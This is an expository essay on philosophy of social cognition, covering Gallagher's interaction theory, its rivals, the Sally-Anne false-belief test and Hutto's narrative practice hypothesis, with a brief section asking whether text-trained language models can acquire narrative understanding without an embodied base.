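# Interaction theory and primary intersubjectivity as the basis of narrative understanding

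## Understanding other people and giving their reasons

Interaction theory is a view in the philosophy of mind about how people understand one another. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher proposed it in 2001 in opposition to the two dominant theories of the time. He holds that, from infancy onwards, we understand others mainly by perceiving them and interacting with them bodily. In his view, children later learn, with the help of stories, to explain people's actions by their reasons, and adults need this skill less often than most philosophers have supposed.

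People can often see what someone is doing but need to be told why. When a woman stands at a locked door and reaches for a set of keys, anyone nearby can see what she is about to do. Gallagher, in *Understanding Others*, uses this case to argue that the door, the keys and her posture reveal her intention at least as well as any guess about what is in her mind. Now suppose a guest puts on his coat and leaves halfway through a party. The others can see that he is going, and perhaps that he is upset, but somebody has to tell them that he left because he believed the host had insulted him.

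That last sentence, an example from the philosopher Daniel Hutto in *The Narrative Practice Hypothesis*, is a reason-explanation, which explains an action by the beliefs and desires for which the person did it. Only a belief appears in the sentence, but the listener supplies the desire. The guest wants not to be insulted, or wants that more than whatever else the party had to offer. The belief and the desire have to fit together to explain the action. Knowing that a man likes yoghurt lets you predict a few things about him, but you understand a good deal more if you know that he eats it at breakfast because he wants to be healthy and believes it will make him so. A full account might also include his fears, his character and his history. Hutto's hypothesis is that children normally learn to give such explanations through stories about people who act for reasons.

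Philosophers call the wider practice that includes reason-explanation "folk psychology." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) defines it as our everyday way of understanding intentional actions in mental terms. Hutto reserves the term, in its strict sense, for explanations and predictions based on a belief and a desire. "Mindreading" is a looser word. Overgaard and Michael (2015), in *The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research*, a critique of interaction theory and its relatives, use it for our ordinary ability to understand others as having beliefs, desires, emotions and sensations, by whatever means. Gallagher ties the word more closely to inference. If you simply see that a friend is angry, you have read her mind in the wide sense but not in the narrow one, so part of the disagreement over how much mindreading people do is about what the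 word means. The wide sense is better for comparing theories because it leaves open how we understand others.

### Theory theory and simulation theory

Overgaard and Michael use an example to set out the two standard accounts of mindreading. You have heard that an acquaintance has just suffered an injustice. When you run into her, you notice that her face is flushed and that she is frowning, and you conclude that she is angry.

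According to theory theory, we attribute mental states by applying a body of general knowledge about minds. In this case, you hold rough generalisations, such as that people who have suffered an injustice tend to be angry, and so do people who frown. You combine these with what you have heard and what you see, and infer that she is angry. The inference need not be conscious, and many theory theorists think it isn't. Theory theorists disagree about where the knowledge comes from. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman think that children work it out from evidence, much as scientists do, while Alan Leslie places it in a module, a specialised mental mechanism that becomes active at some point in development.

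According to simulation theory, you don't need that store of generalisations, because you can use your own mind as a model. You imagine how you would feel if someone had treated you in that way (or if you were making that face), arrive at anger, and attribute it to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates the procedure with a game of chess. To work out your opponent's next move, you imagine having her beliefs and goals, decide what to do as you would for your own moves, and attribute the resulting decision to her. You need to know something about her position in the game, but you don't need a general psychology of chess players.

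The two accounts predict different mistakes. If theory theory is right, you should misjudge your acquaintance when your generalisations do not fit her, whereas if you are simulating, you should misjudge her when she differs from you. For example, if you would shrug off the injustice, you will expect her to do the same unless you correct for the difference. The accounts are hard to distinguish in practice, since a simulator may well use general knowledge to make that correction. Some philosophers now combine the two.

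### The false-belief test

Much of the evidence in this debate comes from a short puppet show. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks a child who has watched all of this where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. Sally has to be wrong about where the marble is, because otherwise a child could answer correctly just by saying where it is, without thinking about Sally. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the original version of this test in 1983, with a boy called Maxi and some chocolate in a kitchen.

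Three-year-olds tend to say that Sally will look in the box, where the object really is, while four-year-olds tend to say the basket. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled the results of 178 studies of this kind. At 30 months, the youngest age in the data, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. At 44 months they were right half the time, and from about 48 months they did reliably better than chance. Nearly all the tasks offered two possible answers, so guessing would give a score of 50%. Children of about 41 months and younger scored significantly below that, which means that they kept naming the object's real location rather than guessing. It made no measurable difference whether the character was a puppet, a drawing or a live person, or whether the experimenter asked where the character would look or what the character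 would think.

Age four is only a rough marker, however. In *White matter maturation is associated with the emergence of Theory of Mind*, the average score rose from 0.08 among three-year-olds to 0.65 among four-year-olds, and the second score was only marginally better than guessing. Wellman and colleagues found that children in several countries move from wrong to right answers, though they do so earlier in some countries than in others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all of this research comes from Western, industrialised societies. Other experimenters have dropped the spoken question and recorded where infants look and for how long. Some report success as early as 13 months, but psychologists still dispute what the infants understand.

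Hutto argues that a child who passes the false-belief test understands less about reasons than psychologists have often assumed. Passing shows that she can ascribe a false belief, but to understand an action as done for a reason, she must also connect that belief with a desire and see how the two produced the action. She could ascribe beliefs by a much simpler rule, such as that people believe whatever they sincerely say. Hutto points to research in which five-year-olds could not yet use their grasp of false belief to draw further inferences about their own and other people's perspectives. A correct answer about the marble, whether from a child or a machine, is therefore evidence of only one of the abilities needed to explain actions by reasons.

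### What the two theories share

Gallagher argues that theory theory and simulation theory both rest on the assumption that minds are hidden. On this assumption, you can see an acquaintance's face but never her anger, so you need a further step to get from one to the other, and the two theories differ only over what that step is. Overgaard and Michael reply that this misdescribes many of the theories' defenders. Jane Heal, a simulation theorist, explicitly allowed that we may perceive some mental states directly. Peter Carruthers, who defends a modular theory theory, has written that "we often see the person as pleased at a compliment". Carruthers is describing the experience, which could still depend on an unconscious inference. But the reply does show that the division between Gallagher's view and the other two is less sharp than he suggests. They still disagree about how much of other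 people's minds we can perceive, and whether this extends beyond basic emotions to anything like a belief.

Gallagher also attributes to both camps the assumption that mindreading, by theory or by simulation, is our main way of understanding other people. He quotes the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, who wrote that we can hardly make sense of behaviour in any other way, and likened the attribution of mental states in humans to echolocation in bats. Gallagher's evidence that simulation theorists share the assumption is weaker. He cites Alvin Goldman, who was attracted to the view that simulation is our default method of mindreading. But that view is about how people read minds when they do, so someone could accept it and still think that people seldom read minds.

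Gallagher challenges this assumption by pointing to ordinary social life. When you walk into a grocery store, you can see who the cashier is and what she is doing, and you need nothing more to buy groceries. If she starts dancing on the counter, you may well wonder what she is thinking, but Gallagher regards such moments as exceptions. His argument relies on what everyday encounters feel like. This is evidence against the view that we consciously theorise about each other all day long, but it has much less force against theorists who think the process is unconscious, because we would not notice such a process.

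The last of the three assumptions is that we relate to other people as observers. Gallagher's main example is the Sally-Anne test, in which the child watches Sally and answers questions about her but never interacts with her. He adds that even the youngest typically developing children in these studies deal quite competently with the experimenter and generally grasp what the experimenter wants of them. In the figures that Wellman and colleagues collected, taking an active part in the task roughly doubled children's odds of answering correctly. But the effect was about the same at every age, and children still shifted from wrong answers to right ones as they got older. So being a bystander cannot be the whole reason why three-year-olds fail. Still, helping an experimenter to move a marble is not the same as interacting with Sally, and the figures do not affect Gallagher's main point, that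 the test leaves out the kind of understanding he cares about most.

### Models that learn from text

A language model trained only on written text is an unusual case relevant to this dispute. Its training data contain an enormous number of accounts of what people did and why, but it has no body and has never perceived a person.

Developers usually train such a model in two stages. In the first, they split a very large body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so a probability of 1 produces no penalty and a probability close to 0 produces a large one. An algorithm then adjusts the network's numerical settings slightly to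 reduce the penalty, and repeats this over the whole body of text, which for large models runs to trillions of tokens. Nobody labels any passage as being about minds, but a story in which Sally comes back for her marble tends to continue differently depending on what she saw, and a network that captures this regularity will predict the next words better than one that does not.

In the second stage, people write examples of good answers, or compare two of the model's answers and mark the better one. Developers commonly train a second network on these judgements to score new answers, then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. The human feedback reaches the model only as text or a number, without the exchange of looks and gestures that takes place between a baby and a parent.

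Many leading models now train on images and sound as well as text, so researchers cannot assume that whatever a current chatbot gets right comes from text alone. On Gallagher's view, pictures and recordings would still leave something out, because he thinks a baby learns by taking part in play with its mother, and a model that processes a video of that play is only an onlooker.

It is not obvious that text alone can give a model the narrative layer, the ability to follow and produce accounts of why people act, if that ability rests on an embodied base. In a child, this base is the face-to-face exchange of the first months and the shared attention to objects that begins at about 9 to 14 months, which the developmental psychologist Colwyn Trevarthen named primary and secondary intersubjectivity. A model without it might produce sentences that look like reason-explanations but lack whatever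 makes them so in a person. Whether reason-explanation can work at all without the embodied base is therefore a harder question than whether text gives a model only the narrative layer and none of the bodily understanding that comes before it in a child.

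## Interaction theory's account of direct social understanding

In Gallagher's view, the embodied base is an ability to see other people's feelings and intentions in what they do, and to respond to them. The idea that feelings are visible is older than his theory. Max Scheler, an early phenomenologist (a philosopher who starts from a close description of experience), wrote in 1923 that we believe we are directly acquainted with another person's joy in his laughter, his sorrow in his tears and his shame in his blushing. Scheler knew the objection that perception consists only of physical sensations, so nobody can perceive joy, and answered that the objector should set aside this doubtful theory and look at the experience itself.

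Ludwig Wittgenstein similarly wrote that he generally sees fear in another person rather than surmising it, and he asked whether you look into yourself to recognise the fury in someone's face. Gallagher uses the remark about fear against theory theory, since surmising is a kind of inference, and the question about fury against simulation theory, since a simulator consults her own mind. But Scheler and Wittgenstein were describing what it is like to see an emotion, so their remarks, like Gallagher's own appeal to everyday experience, give little reason to reject theories of unconscious inference.

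Trevarthen traced the ability to understand others directly to exchanges between young babies and their mothers, which he called primary intersubjectivity. In *The practice of mind*, Gallagher (2001) argued that primary intersubjectivity comes first in development and remains our primary way of understanding the people we interact with, rather than merely preparing the child to acquire a theory of mind later. Studies of babies can support his claim about development, but his claim about adults needs separate evidence.

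### Primary intersubjectivity

Gallagher traces these abilities back to birth. He cites experiments in which newborns pick out a human face from the objects around them and imitate its gestures. Young infants are also drawn to the movements of living things and to their mother's voice, and they vocalise and gesture in time with the person in front of them. At 5 to 7 months they can detect that a tone of voice and a facial expression convey the same emotion. At 9 months they follow another person's gaze, and at 10 or 11 months they can divide some continuous actions at the points where one intention ends and the next begins.

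According to Gallagher, all this gives infants a "non-mentalistic" understanding of other people's intentions by the end of the first year. He means that a baby sees a movement as aimed at something without attributing a belief or desire to the person making it.

Timing matters as much as expression. Babies become upset when their mother holds her face still, or when they see a recording of her instead of her live image. Gallagher's *Joint attention, joint action, and participatory sense making* cites evidence that from about 3 months infants prefer responses that come slightly late or do not quite match their own behaviour to exact, immediate ones. Falling out of step and back into it keeps the exchange going. Gallagher compares this to a tango, which neither dancer could create alone and neither fully controls. He would not call it interaction if one person had complete control over the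 other.

### Secondary intersubjectivity

Around their first birthday, infants go beyond face-to-face play and begin to connect what people do with the things and places around them, which Trevarthen and Penelope Hubley called secondary intersubjectivity. They make this transition through joint attention. Between about 9 and 14 months, a child starts to look back and forth between another person's eyes and the object that person is looking at, checking that they are both still attending to it. She learns to point at about the same age. She can now understand that someone wants food or means to open a door. By 18 months, a child who watches an adult try and fail to do something with a toy will pick it up and do what the adult was trying to do. Since she has seen only the failed attempt, she must have understood its goal.

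Children also learn about objects through joint attention. If an adult looks at something with disgust, the child learns about the object as well as about the adult. Gallagher therefore distinguishes understanding another person from "participatory sense-making", Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo's term for making sense of the world together with others. He thinks both depend on interaction and joint attention contributes to both.

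The philosopher John Campbell has summarised a rival explanation of joint attention, in which you know what I am attending to, intend to attend to it too, and know that I am attending to it partly because you are. Gallagher thinks this is too demanding for a child under one. He proposes that the coordination consists mainly of movement and feeling, and gives the example of two friends in a pasture who see cattle stampeding towards them. Their eyes meet, one grabs the other's arm and yells, and they run. Gallagher asks what else there is to explain. However, the friends are adults who already have concepts of attention and belief, so the example cannot show that those concepts play no part. The argument from the infant's age is better, but it works mainly against theories that require explicit reasoning, because a specialised module could produce this understanding without the infant having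 to reason about anything.

In *Inference or interaction* (2008), Gallagher argued that primary and secondary intersubjectivity remain our ordinary basis for understanding others in adulthood, and that later skills in folk psychology or simulation do not replace them. These abilities also become more sophisticated with age, as when ranch workers lift a young horse to its feet together with hardly a word. His book *Action and Interaction* (2020) follows the same order, from face-to-face exchange to joint attention to direct perception. It makes this account part of a wider project that, as Banega notes in a review, also includes social philosophy.

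A theory theorist could agree that the infant's abilities persist. The disagreement is about how much of adult understanding they account for.

### The locked door

Gallagher's example of a woman at a locked door shows how the two kinds of intersubjectivity work together. You see her hand move towards the keys, where she is looking, how she is standing and perhaps that she is in a hurry. From the setting, you know that the door is locked and that people open locks with keys. If she made the same movement at a café table, she might be about to leave or stopping the keys from sliding off, so you need both the movement and the setting to know what she is doing.

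Gallagher's point is partly about the level at which we understand actions. We normally see somebody about to open a door, not a sequence of muscle contractions, and we don't normally look beyond the action to a set of beliefs. Gallagher writes that "the world itself does much of the work", drawing here on the psychologist James Gibson, who held that we perceive things in terms of what we could do with them.

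You still cannot see whose house it is, why she wants to go in or whether she expects to find anyone there, and a calm burglar with stolen keys might look just like the owner. A theory theorist could add that you have tacitly assumed she believes the door is locked, since her reaching for the keys would puzzle you if you learned that she thought it was unlocked. Gallagher could answer that you took the door to be locked for her as well as for you, and that you need to consider her belief separately only when it might differ from the facts. That seems a fair description of ordinary cases, but it also shows why the false-belief test is harder than the locked-door case. You cannot tell from Sally's situation where she will look unless you keep track of what she has missed.

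Some intentions are also easier to see than others. Gallagher and Varga (2013), in *Social Constraints on the Direct Perception of Emotions and Intentions*, use a distinction from the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie:

- A distal intention is a plan formed in advance, such as deciding to buy a car next week.
- A proximate intention guides what you do in the situation, such as kicking the tyres at the dealership.
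- A motor intention specifies the exact movements, such as how you stand in order to kick.

The motor intention of the woman at the door is in her reach and grip, and her proximate intention is to open the door. Her distal intention might be to fetch her passport before a flight. Gallagher and Varga claim that we can perceive motor and proximate intentions. They allow that distal intentions may sometimes require inference or simulation, but argue that even then we have to start from what we see in the movement.

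One objection is that we still infer the intention from the movement. They reply that the movement constitutes the motor intention, so there is no further intention to infer. Their example is a philosopher who reaches for his coffee while absorbed in a problem. He never decided to take a drink, and his only intention is the one in his reaching movement. They also cite experiments in which people could often tell what a movement was for from the movement alone. The coffee example is convincing because the philosopher is barely thinking about the coffee. The woman at the door, however, has probably decided to go in, and it is less clear that her decision consists only in the movement of her hand.

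### Whether mental states can be perceived

Gallagher calls perception "smart" when it already includes recognition. His example in *Direct perception in the intersubjective context* (2008) is seeing your own red car. You see it as your car, without first seeing an unrecognised red mass and then working out that it is yours. He thinks you can see the anger in a frown in the same way.

Three claims are easy to confuse here: that we can perceive some mental states, that perception usually gives us enough to understand other people, and that interacting with someone gives us something that watching her would not. You could accept that anger is visible, for example, and still think that seeing it contributes only a little to understanding anyone.

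The view that Gallagher attacks does have defenders, although Heal and Carruthers allow that we can see some mental states. Gallagher and Varga quote Wellman, who wrote in 1990 that beliefs and desires are "private, internal and not observable in others".

Overgaard and Michael's more general argument does not depend on what any particular theorist has said. Following the philosopher Gregory Currie, they treat theory theory and simulation theory as broad research programmes that can apply to unconscious as well as conscious processes. Suppose your visual system stores information about how angry people look and uses it to produce your experience of an acquaintance's anger. You would simply see that she is angry, as Gallagher says, and theory theory would be right about how you did it. Simulation theory could be right instead if the unconscious process used your own emotional responses as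 a model. Mitchell Herschbach had made the same point in 2008. On this argument, direct perception describes what we experience, and the rival theories can still explain what produces the experience.

The car example does not help Gallagher here, because you could not see the car as yours unless your brain had stored something about what it looks like. Jane Suilin Lavelle, a philosopher who defends a version of theory theory, accepts that we might observe mental states but adds that "one requires a theory in order to observe them". A radiologist's medical knowledge helps her see a fracture where an untrained person sees only grey smudges. Carruthers thinks that infants get the knowledge they need from an innate module that starts working at about 6 months. Gallagher and Varga group him with Lavelle, Pierre Jacob and Shannon Spaulding as theorists who discount how social perception feels and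 explain it mainly by unconscious processes that make up for meagre perceptual input.

Gallagher replies that a motor intention is in the movement itself. This answers the charge that intentions are hidden, but it doesn't show that we recognise them without inference. We may still have to infer an intention that is in plain view, just as you may have to work out the meaning of a badly written note even though every word is on the page.

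Gallagher has a separate reply to the claim that the brain simulates other people's states unconsciously. The usual evidence for this claim is mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action. Gallagher argues that their activity lacks two essential features of simulation. A simulator controls the model she uses, but another person's action triggers mirror neurons automatically. Simulation also involves pretending that one's own states belong to someone else, and mirror neuron activity doesn't distinguish one's own actions from another person's. Some simulation theorists, including Goldman, have therefore adopted a weaker definition, which requires only that your state match the other person's. Gallagher objects that you can understand someone's pleasure in picking up an insect even as you recoil in disgust, when neither your feelings nor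 your movements match his. This is a good objection to the view that understanding always requires a match, but it doesn't affect theory theory, which doesn't require one.

Gallagher and Varga also consider a difficulty for their own view. Social psychologists have found that racial bias and dehumanisation affect how people respond to members of other groups, even at a basic bodily level. If cultural beliefs can shape or interrupt what we see in another person, our perception of them seems less direct. Gallagher and Varga reply that these findings count against an innate, hardwired module for understanding minds. They may be right, but the findings are much less of a problem for Gopnik and Wellman, who think we understand minds through a learned theory, which could easily vary between groups.

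None of Gallagher's replies rules out unconscious inference, but his critics also have to say what would count against it. If any use of stored information counts as applying a theory, then recognising your own car is theorising, and theory theory is no longer a distinctive account of how we understand people. To settle the matter, we would need to know whether the brain uses general information specifically about mental states when we see anger, or only the sort of learning involved in recognising anything.

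Complex beliefs are a different problem. Overgaard and Michael borrow an example from Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill, the belief that Noah was not the only person who could have survived the flood. No posture or tone of voice could reveal that belief. Gallagher accepts that people's behaviour is often ambiguous, that they do not always reveal their thoughts, and that perception cannot reach their innermost states. He adds that when we do suspect there is more going on, it is because of something we perceived. Gallagher and Varga argue similarly that being fooled by a liar does not show that you never see intentions, just as mistaking a stranger's car for yours does not show that you never see cars. They can therefore still claim that we see some mental states, but they concede that we cannot see many of the beliefs people cite as reasons.

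### Whether perception is usually enough

Gallagher's theory depends more on how much we can learn about others by perception than on whether we can perceive anything mental at all, and he has not always described that amount in the same way. In the paper with the car example, he wrote that for the most part perception gives us "sufficient information for understanding others". In *Understanding Others*, he says that perception gives us a significant amount of important information, but that what we pick up from another person's body alone is far from sufficient for a rich understanding of her.

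The two statements are compatible if "perception" covers much more than the body. Gallagher includes the setting, the other person's social role, your past dealings with her and the norms you both grew up with. José Luis Bermúdez has argued similarly that we deal smoothly with waiters and bus drivers because we know what their jobs involve, and that we need not attribute beliefs or desires to them. On a busy road, you can expect other cars to keep to the correct side without wondering what their drivers are thinking. Overgaard and Michael grant such cases for the sake of argument, but in them we rely mostly on knowledge of roles and rules. Gallagher can say that this knowledge informs perception. That makes his claim easier to defend, but it also obscures what perception contributes by itself.

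Overgaard and Michael's counterexample is a first date. You watch the other person closely for signs of boredom or pleasure, and you wonder what he thinks of you. You do this because a date is about taking an interest in his thoughts, not because ordinary understanding has broken down, and the evening may be going very well. Gallagher and the philosopher Dan Zahavi have suggested that when we want to know how people feel, we mostly just ask them. This would be awkward on a first date, and even elsewhere we often ask because we have already noticed that something is wrong.

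Gallagher could fairly say that you see much of what your date feels, such as the boredom in his face. Whether that counts as mindreading depends on what you mean by the word. But you may also wonder whether he meant a remark as a compliment, or whether he suggested another drink because he likes you or because he is polite. These are questions about his reasons, and people often ask them when nothing strange has happened. Gallagher's comparison with a cashier who dances on the counter therefore makes such questions seem rarer than they are. Overgaard and Michael acknowledge that it would be hard to establish how common they are, and that people's intuitions will differ.

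In *Toward an integrative account of social cognition*, Bohl and van den Bos (2012) make the related criticism that interaction theory and similar theories concentrate on honest, smooth and cooperative interactions. When people compete or misunderstand each other, they have more reason to think about what the other side believes and wants. For instance, a buyer haggling over a used car can easily see that the seller wants to sell it, but she would also like to know the lowest price he would accept, which he is trying to hide.

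### What interaction adds

Overgaard and Michael test several versions of the claim that interaction matters. Our ancestors very likely evolved the ability to read minds because they lived in intensely social groups, but hardly anyone disputes that. Children probably need a great deal of interaction to develop the ability normally, but this is compatible with the rival theories too. Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff, for example, emphasise games of mutual imitation, and Brian Scholl and Leslie think social interaction triggers and tunes the innate module.

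Overgaard and Michael argue against the bolder claim that you can see another person's emotions only while you are interacting with her. They find it implausible because films would be dull if we could not see what the characters felt. They accept that interaction often, though not always, helps. A bystander to a heated argument, for example, may notice that one person is sad before the other person arguing does. They cite a study in which people recognised joy and anger more readily when the face was looking at them, and fear and sadness more readily when it was looking away.

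In 2010 Gallagher, De Jaegher and Di Paolo defended the stronger view that interaction can be a constituent of social understanding, not just an enabling condition for it. An enabling condition must be present for an ability to arise or operate, while a constituent is part of the ability itself. They relied on an experiment in which two blindfolded people each used a mouse to move a sensor along the same virtual line. Each participant felt a tap on the finger when their sensor met the other's sensor, a stationary object or a "shadow" that copied the other's movements at a fixed distance. Participants had to click when they thought they had met the other person.

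Most of the clicks came when the two sensors were in contact. Yet in any single encounter, participants were just as likely to click on the shadow as on the person. They did well overall because they met each other much more often than they met the shadows, since contact is more stable when both people are searching. Gallagher and his co-authors concluded that the interaction itself produced a result that others would attribute to mechanisms in each individual.

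Overgaard and Michael reply that the interaction only gave participants more opportunities to be right. The participants could have formed each judgement by a simple rule, such as "anything that moves is the other person". If the experimenters had given people electric shocks whenever they strayed too far apart, their scores would probably have gone up too, but nobody would say the shocks were part of their understanding. This is a strong objection if social understanding consists of judgements about other people, but Gallagher thinks that responding to someone appropriately can itself be a way of understanding her. Overgaard and Michael answer that if interacting is enough for understanding, then interaction is part of understanding by definition, and the experiment was unnecessary. They do not rule out that interaction could be part of understanding in other cases.

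Gallagher's most promising answer is that interaction changes what there is to understand. He writes that when he interacts with someone, his own actions and reactions help to constitute the meaning of the other person's actions. Suppose a friend makes a rude remark about your coat. If you laugh, it becomes a joke between you, and if you go quiet, she may apologise. Someone at the next table could follow this, but only you and your friend could settle what the remark came to mean. Your feelings are also part of the exchange. As Bohl and van den Bos point out, if you see that someone is angry, you may become afraid, and a theory of how you recognised the anger doesn't explain the fear. Interactionists treat such responses as a source of information about the situation, which participants have and onlookers lack even if both can see the anger.

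### Combining the approaches

Several authors have tried to end the dispute by arguing that each theory explains part of social understanding. Bohl and van den Bos distinguish Type 1 processes, which are fast, efficient and relatively inflexible, from Type 2 processes, which are slow, laborious and flexible. They suggest that interaction theory mostly describes Type 1 processes, while theory theory and simulation theory focus more on Type 2. They propose that both types operate in most real encounters and can influence each other. On a first date, for example, you might respond to a smile without thinking while wondering what a pause meant.

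This is a sensible description of everyday life, and it fits Gallagher's admission that we sometimes theorise or simulate. But it doesn't resolve the disagreement about unconscious inference, because inferences can be fast. The module Carruthers describes would be as quick and automatic as any process Gallagher proposes.

In *Prospects for direct social perception*, Wiltshire, Lobato and colleagues (2015) address this gap by asking what information is available to a perceiver. Some features of a person's movement may be lawfully connected with what she is doing or could do, and the perceiver can pick this up directly. Other features are only cues, which go with several possible states of mind, so the perceiver has to infer which one is present. For example, the way someone lifts a box might vary reliably with its weight, whereas a frown could mean anger, concentration or bright sunlight.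 With this distinction, experimenters can investigate, one mental state at a time, what had been an argument about definitions. Wiltshire and colleagues say that lawful information supports direct perception of opportunities for social interaction, but only "perhaps" of mental states.

Gallagher has been wary of such combinations. In *Deep and dynamic interaction* (2009), he agreed with De Jaegher that defenders of more cognitive theories might try to appropriate parts of interaction theory, and said that Currie and Herschbach had already begun to do so. Gallagher and Varga later complained that theorists who make room for perception still insist on adding a step of theory or simulation. In *Why Direct Social Perception Theory Needs To Be More Gibsonian* (2025), Meyer and Baggs report that the older view of mental states as private and unobservable still dominates the debate. They want defenders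 of direct perception to rely more on Gibson, whose ideas Gallagher had used to explain how a door and a set of keys can help us see what someone is about to do.

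## Narrative competence and how it might depend on the embodied base

Suppose the woman with the keys unlocks the door and goes in. She takes a clock from the mantelpiece, puts her keys down where it stood and leaves, pulling the door shut behind her. If you watched through the window, you would understand each of her movements, and you might see from her face that she was upset. But you would have no idea why she did it.

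Somebody would have to tell you a story to explain it. The house belongs to the woman's sister, and the two lived there together until they fell out over their father's will. The clock was his. Last week a neighbour told the woman that her sister was having it valued. Her sister only wanted to insure it, but the woman concluded that her sister meant to sell it. She wants the clock to stay in the family but has never been good at asking for things, so she waited until her sister was at work. She left the keys because she does not intend to come back.

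### What a story adds

Much of what explains the woman's behaviour, including the quarrel and the neighbour's remark, happened before you looked through the window, so you could not have seen or heard it. In *Understanding others through primary interaction and narrative practice* (2008), Gallagher and Hutto accept that people "do not wear their reasons for action on their sleeves". They think mature understanding combines the two kinds of intersubjectivity with narrative competence, the ability to follow and tell stories like this one.

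They borrow a minimal definition of narrative from the philosopher Peter Lamarque. A narrative depicts at least two events over time, with some connection between them that is looser than a logical one. Hutto, in *Narrative and Understanding Persons*, describes narratives more fully as coherent but selective accounts of a unique series of events. The story of the clock, for example, leaves out what the woman had for breakfast. Hutto concedes that philosophers have no agreed definition.

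A story can meet either definition without giving anyone's reasons. This one gives the woman's reasons because it joins a belief to a desire. Her brother-in-law might also believe that the clock is for sale, but if he wants the money, he will leave it where it is. The woman had wanted for years to keep the clock in the family, but she took it only when she came to believe that it was about to be sold.

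You may know the belief and desire behind someone's action and still be puzzled by it. Gallagher and Hutto argue that when we hear someone's reason, we also check whether it makes sense, both for people in general and for this person. A stranger might ask why the woman didn't just phone her sister, but someone who knows her would not need to ask, because taking the clock in secret is in character. Gallagher and Hutto quote the philosopher David Velleman, who describes reasons as "the elements of a possible storyline".

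The listener can also know things the woman does not. The philosopher Peter Goldie, whose work Hutto introduces in the same volume, argues that we sometimes have to stand back from a person's point of view to judge her situation properly. You know the clock was never for sale, so you can see her visit as a sad mistake, which she cannot yet do.

### Asking the person who acted

Gallagher and Hutto describe several ways to find out why an American student called Laura is going to India. If you don't know her, you can only draw on what you know about American students, some of whom think of India as a romantic place to learn meditation. If you know that she wants to help children in poor countries, you can make a better guess. Or you can ask her. She might lie or deceive herself, but Gallagher and Hutto consider asking the most secure way to learn her reasons.

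Hutto generalizes this into a distinction between third-person accounts, in which an onlooker works out somebody else's reasons, and second-person accounts, in which the person who acted gives her own reasons in conversation. He thinks that third-person accounts are seldom right and tend to fail most when we need them most. You can easily guess why a student might go to India, but few people would need an explanation. A woman who leaves her keys in place of a clock does need explaining, and the neighbours could suspect a burglary or a divorce without getting near the truth. She could also fit her explanation to the person asking, telling her sister why she hadn't phoned and a police officer how she got in.

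Hutto concludes that we learn and use reason-explanation mainly in conversation, and he calls speculation about other people's reasons "at best a peripheral and parasitic use" of it. This goes further than the examples justify, because people often can't ask. The woman acted on a guess about her sister's plans, and the buyer haggling over a used car has to guess too. De Bruin and de Haan make a related criticism in *Enactivism & Social Cognition*, where they doubt that misunderstandings are as exceptional as Gallagher suggests. They quote De Jaegher, who regards misunderstandings as an ordinary part of social life and a good opportunity to learn about each other.

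A person can also give a second-person account without being physically present. If the woman explained herself in a letter, her sister could understand her reasons without seeing her face. So even if Hutto is right that we mainly learn people's reasons from the people themselves, it does not follow that we need bodily contact with them at the time.

### Learning reasons from stories

According to Hutto, giving reason-explanations requires several abilities:

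- a practical understanding of attitudes such as belief and desire
- the ability to represent what someone believes or desires, for example that the clock is for sale
- an understanding of how these attitudes interact with each other and with perception and emotion
- the ability to apply all this to a particular person, allowing for her character and circumstances

Hutto argues that children already have some grasp of belief and desire before they can explain anyone's reasons. Two-year-olds know, for instance, that different people want different things. He uses the narrative practice hypothesis to explain how children learn to combine beliefs with desires and to apply them to particular people.

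His main example is "Little Red Riding Hood". She wants her grandmother to feel better and thinks a basket of treats will help, so she carries one through the woods. At the house she mistakes the wolf for her grandmother. When she realises who he is, she runs away because she knows wolves can hurt people. Children who hear many such stories meet the same pattern in characters who want different things and make different mistakes.

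The person telling the story matters too. A parent might do the wolf's voice, supply a motive the text leaves out, ask why Red Riding Hood ran away and correct the child's answer. Parent and child attend jointly to the story, much as they did to toys when the child was one. Hutto expects children to pick up a practical skill this way, without extracting general rules. He compares reason-explanation with chess and cricket, which have rules but do not rest on a theory. A theory theorist could agree with Hutto about how children learn from bedtime stories and still insist that they learn a theory.

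The hypothesis has some experimental support. Gallagher and Hutto cite Guajardo and Watson, who found that training with stories improved children's performance on false-belief tests, though they described the improvement as "at least modest". But Gallagher and Hutto also point out that many false-belief tests take the form of a story, so the training may only have made the children better at following the test. Hutto also insists that doing better on these tests is not the same as understanding reasons. And most of the children who take them are Western and grow up surrounded by stories of the right kind, so we can learn little from their results about how children would manage without such stories.

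Hutto also argues that the belief-desire pattern is easy to learn. If you replaced the mental words in "Little Red Riding Hood" with neutral symbols, you could still detect the structure that connects them with actions. Simple artificial neural networks can learn to tell nouns from verbs and to handle some embedded clauses, and Hutto thinks the belief-desire pattern is simpler than even the most basic grammar. He uses this argument against the idea that children must be born with a theory of mind. But it also implies that a system with no body could learn the pattern from text. If the embodied base is essential to reason-explanation, it must contribute something other than this pattern.

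### Where Gallagher and Hutto differ

Gallagher and Hutto agree about a great deal. In *Narrative practice and understanding reasons*, Hutto (2006) called Gallagher's claim that we understand others mainly through real interaction "music to my ears". But their interests in narrative differ. As de Bruin and de Haan observe, Gallagher emphasises how a story can help us understand someone directly, without folk psychology, whereas Hutto wants to explain folk psychology itself.

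Their joint chapter allows for both. If you know how families quarrel over heirlooms, you might see that the woman took the clock as a move in such a quarrel, without considering what she believed. That may be enough for you to stay out of it. But it doesn't explain why she took the clock last week rather than a year ago, or show that she might return it if she learned about the insurance. You need to know what she believed to understand those things, so Gallagher's version of narrative understanding cannot replace Hutto's.

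Gallagher and Hutto also describe the embodied base differently. Gallagher says that we perceive anger in another person's face. Hutto prefers to say that the person's anger moves us directly, and de Bruin and de Haan agree with him. When a baby shrinks from an angry voice, for example, Gallagher would say that the baby perceives the anger, while Hutto would say only that she responds to it.

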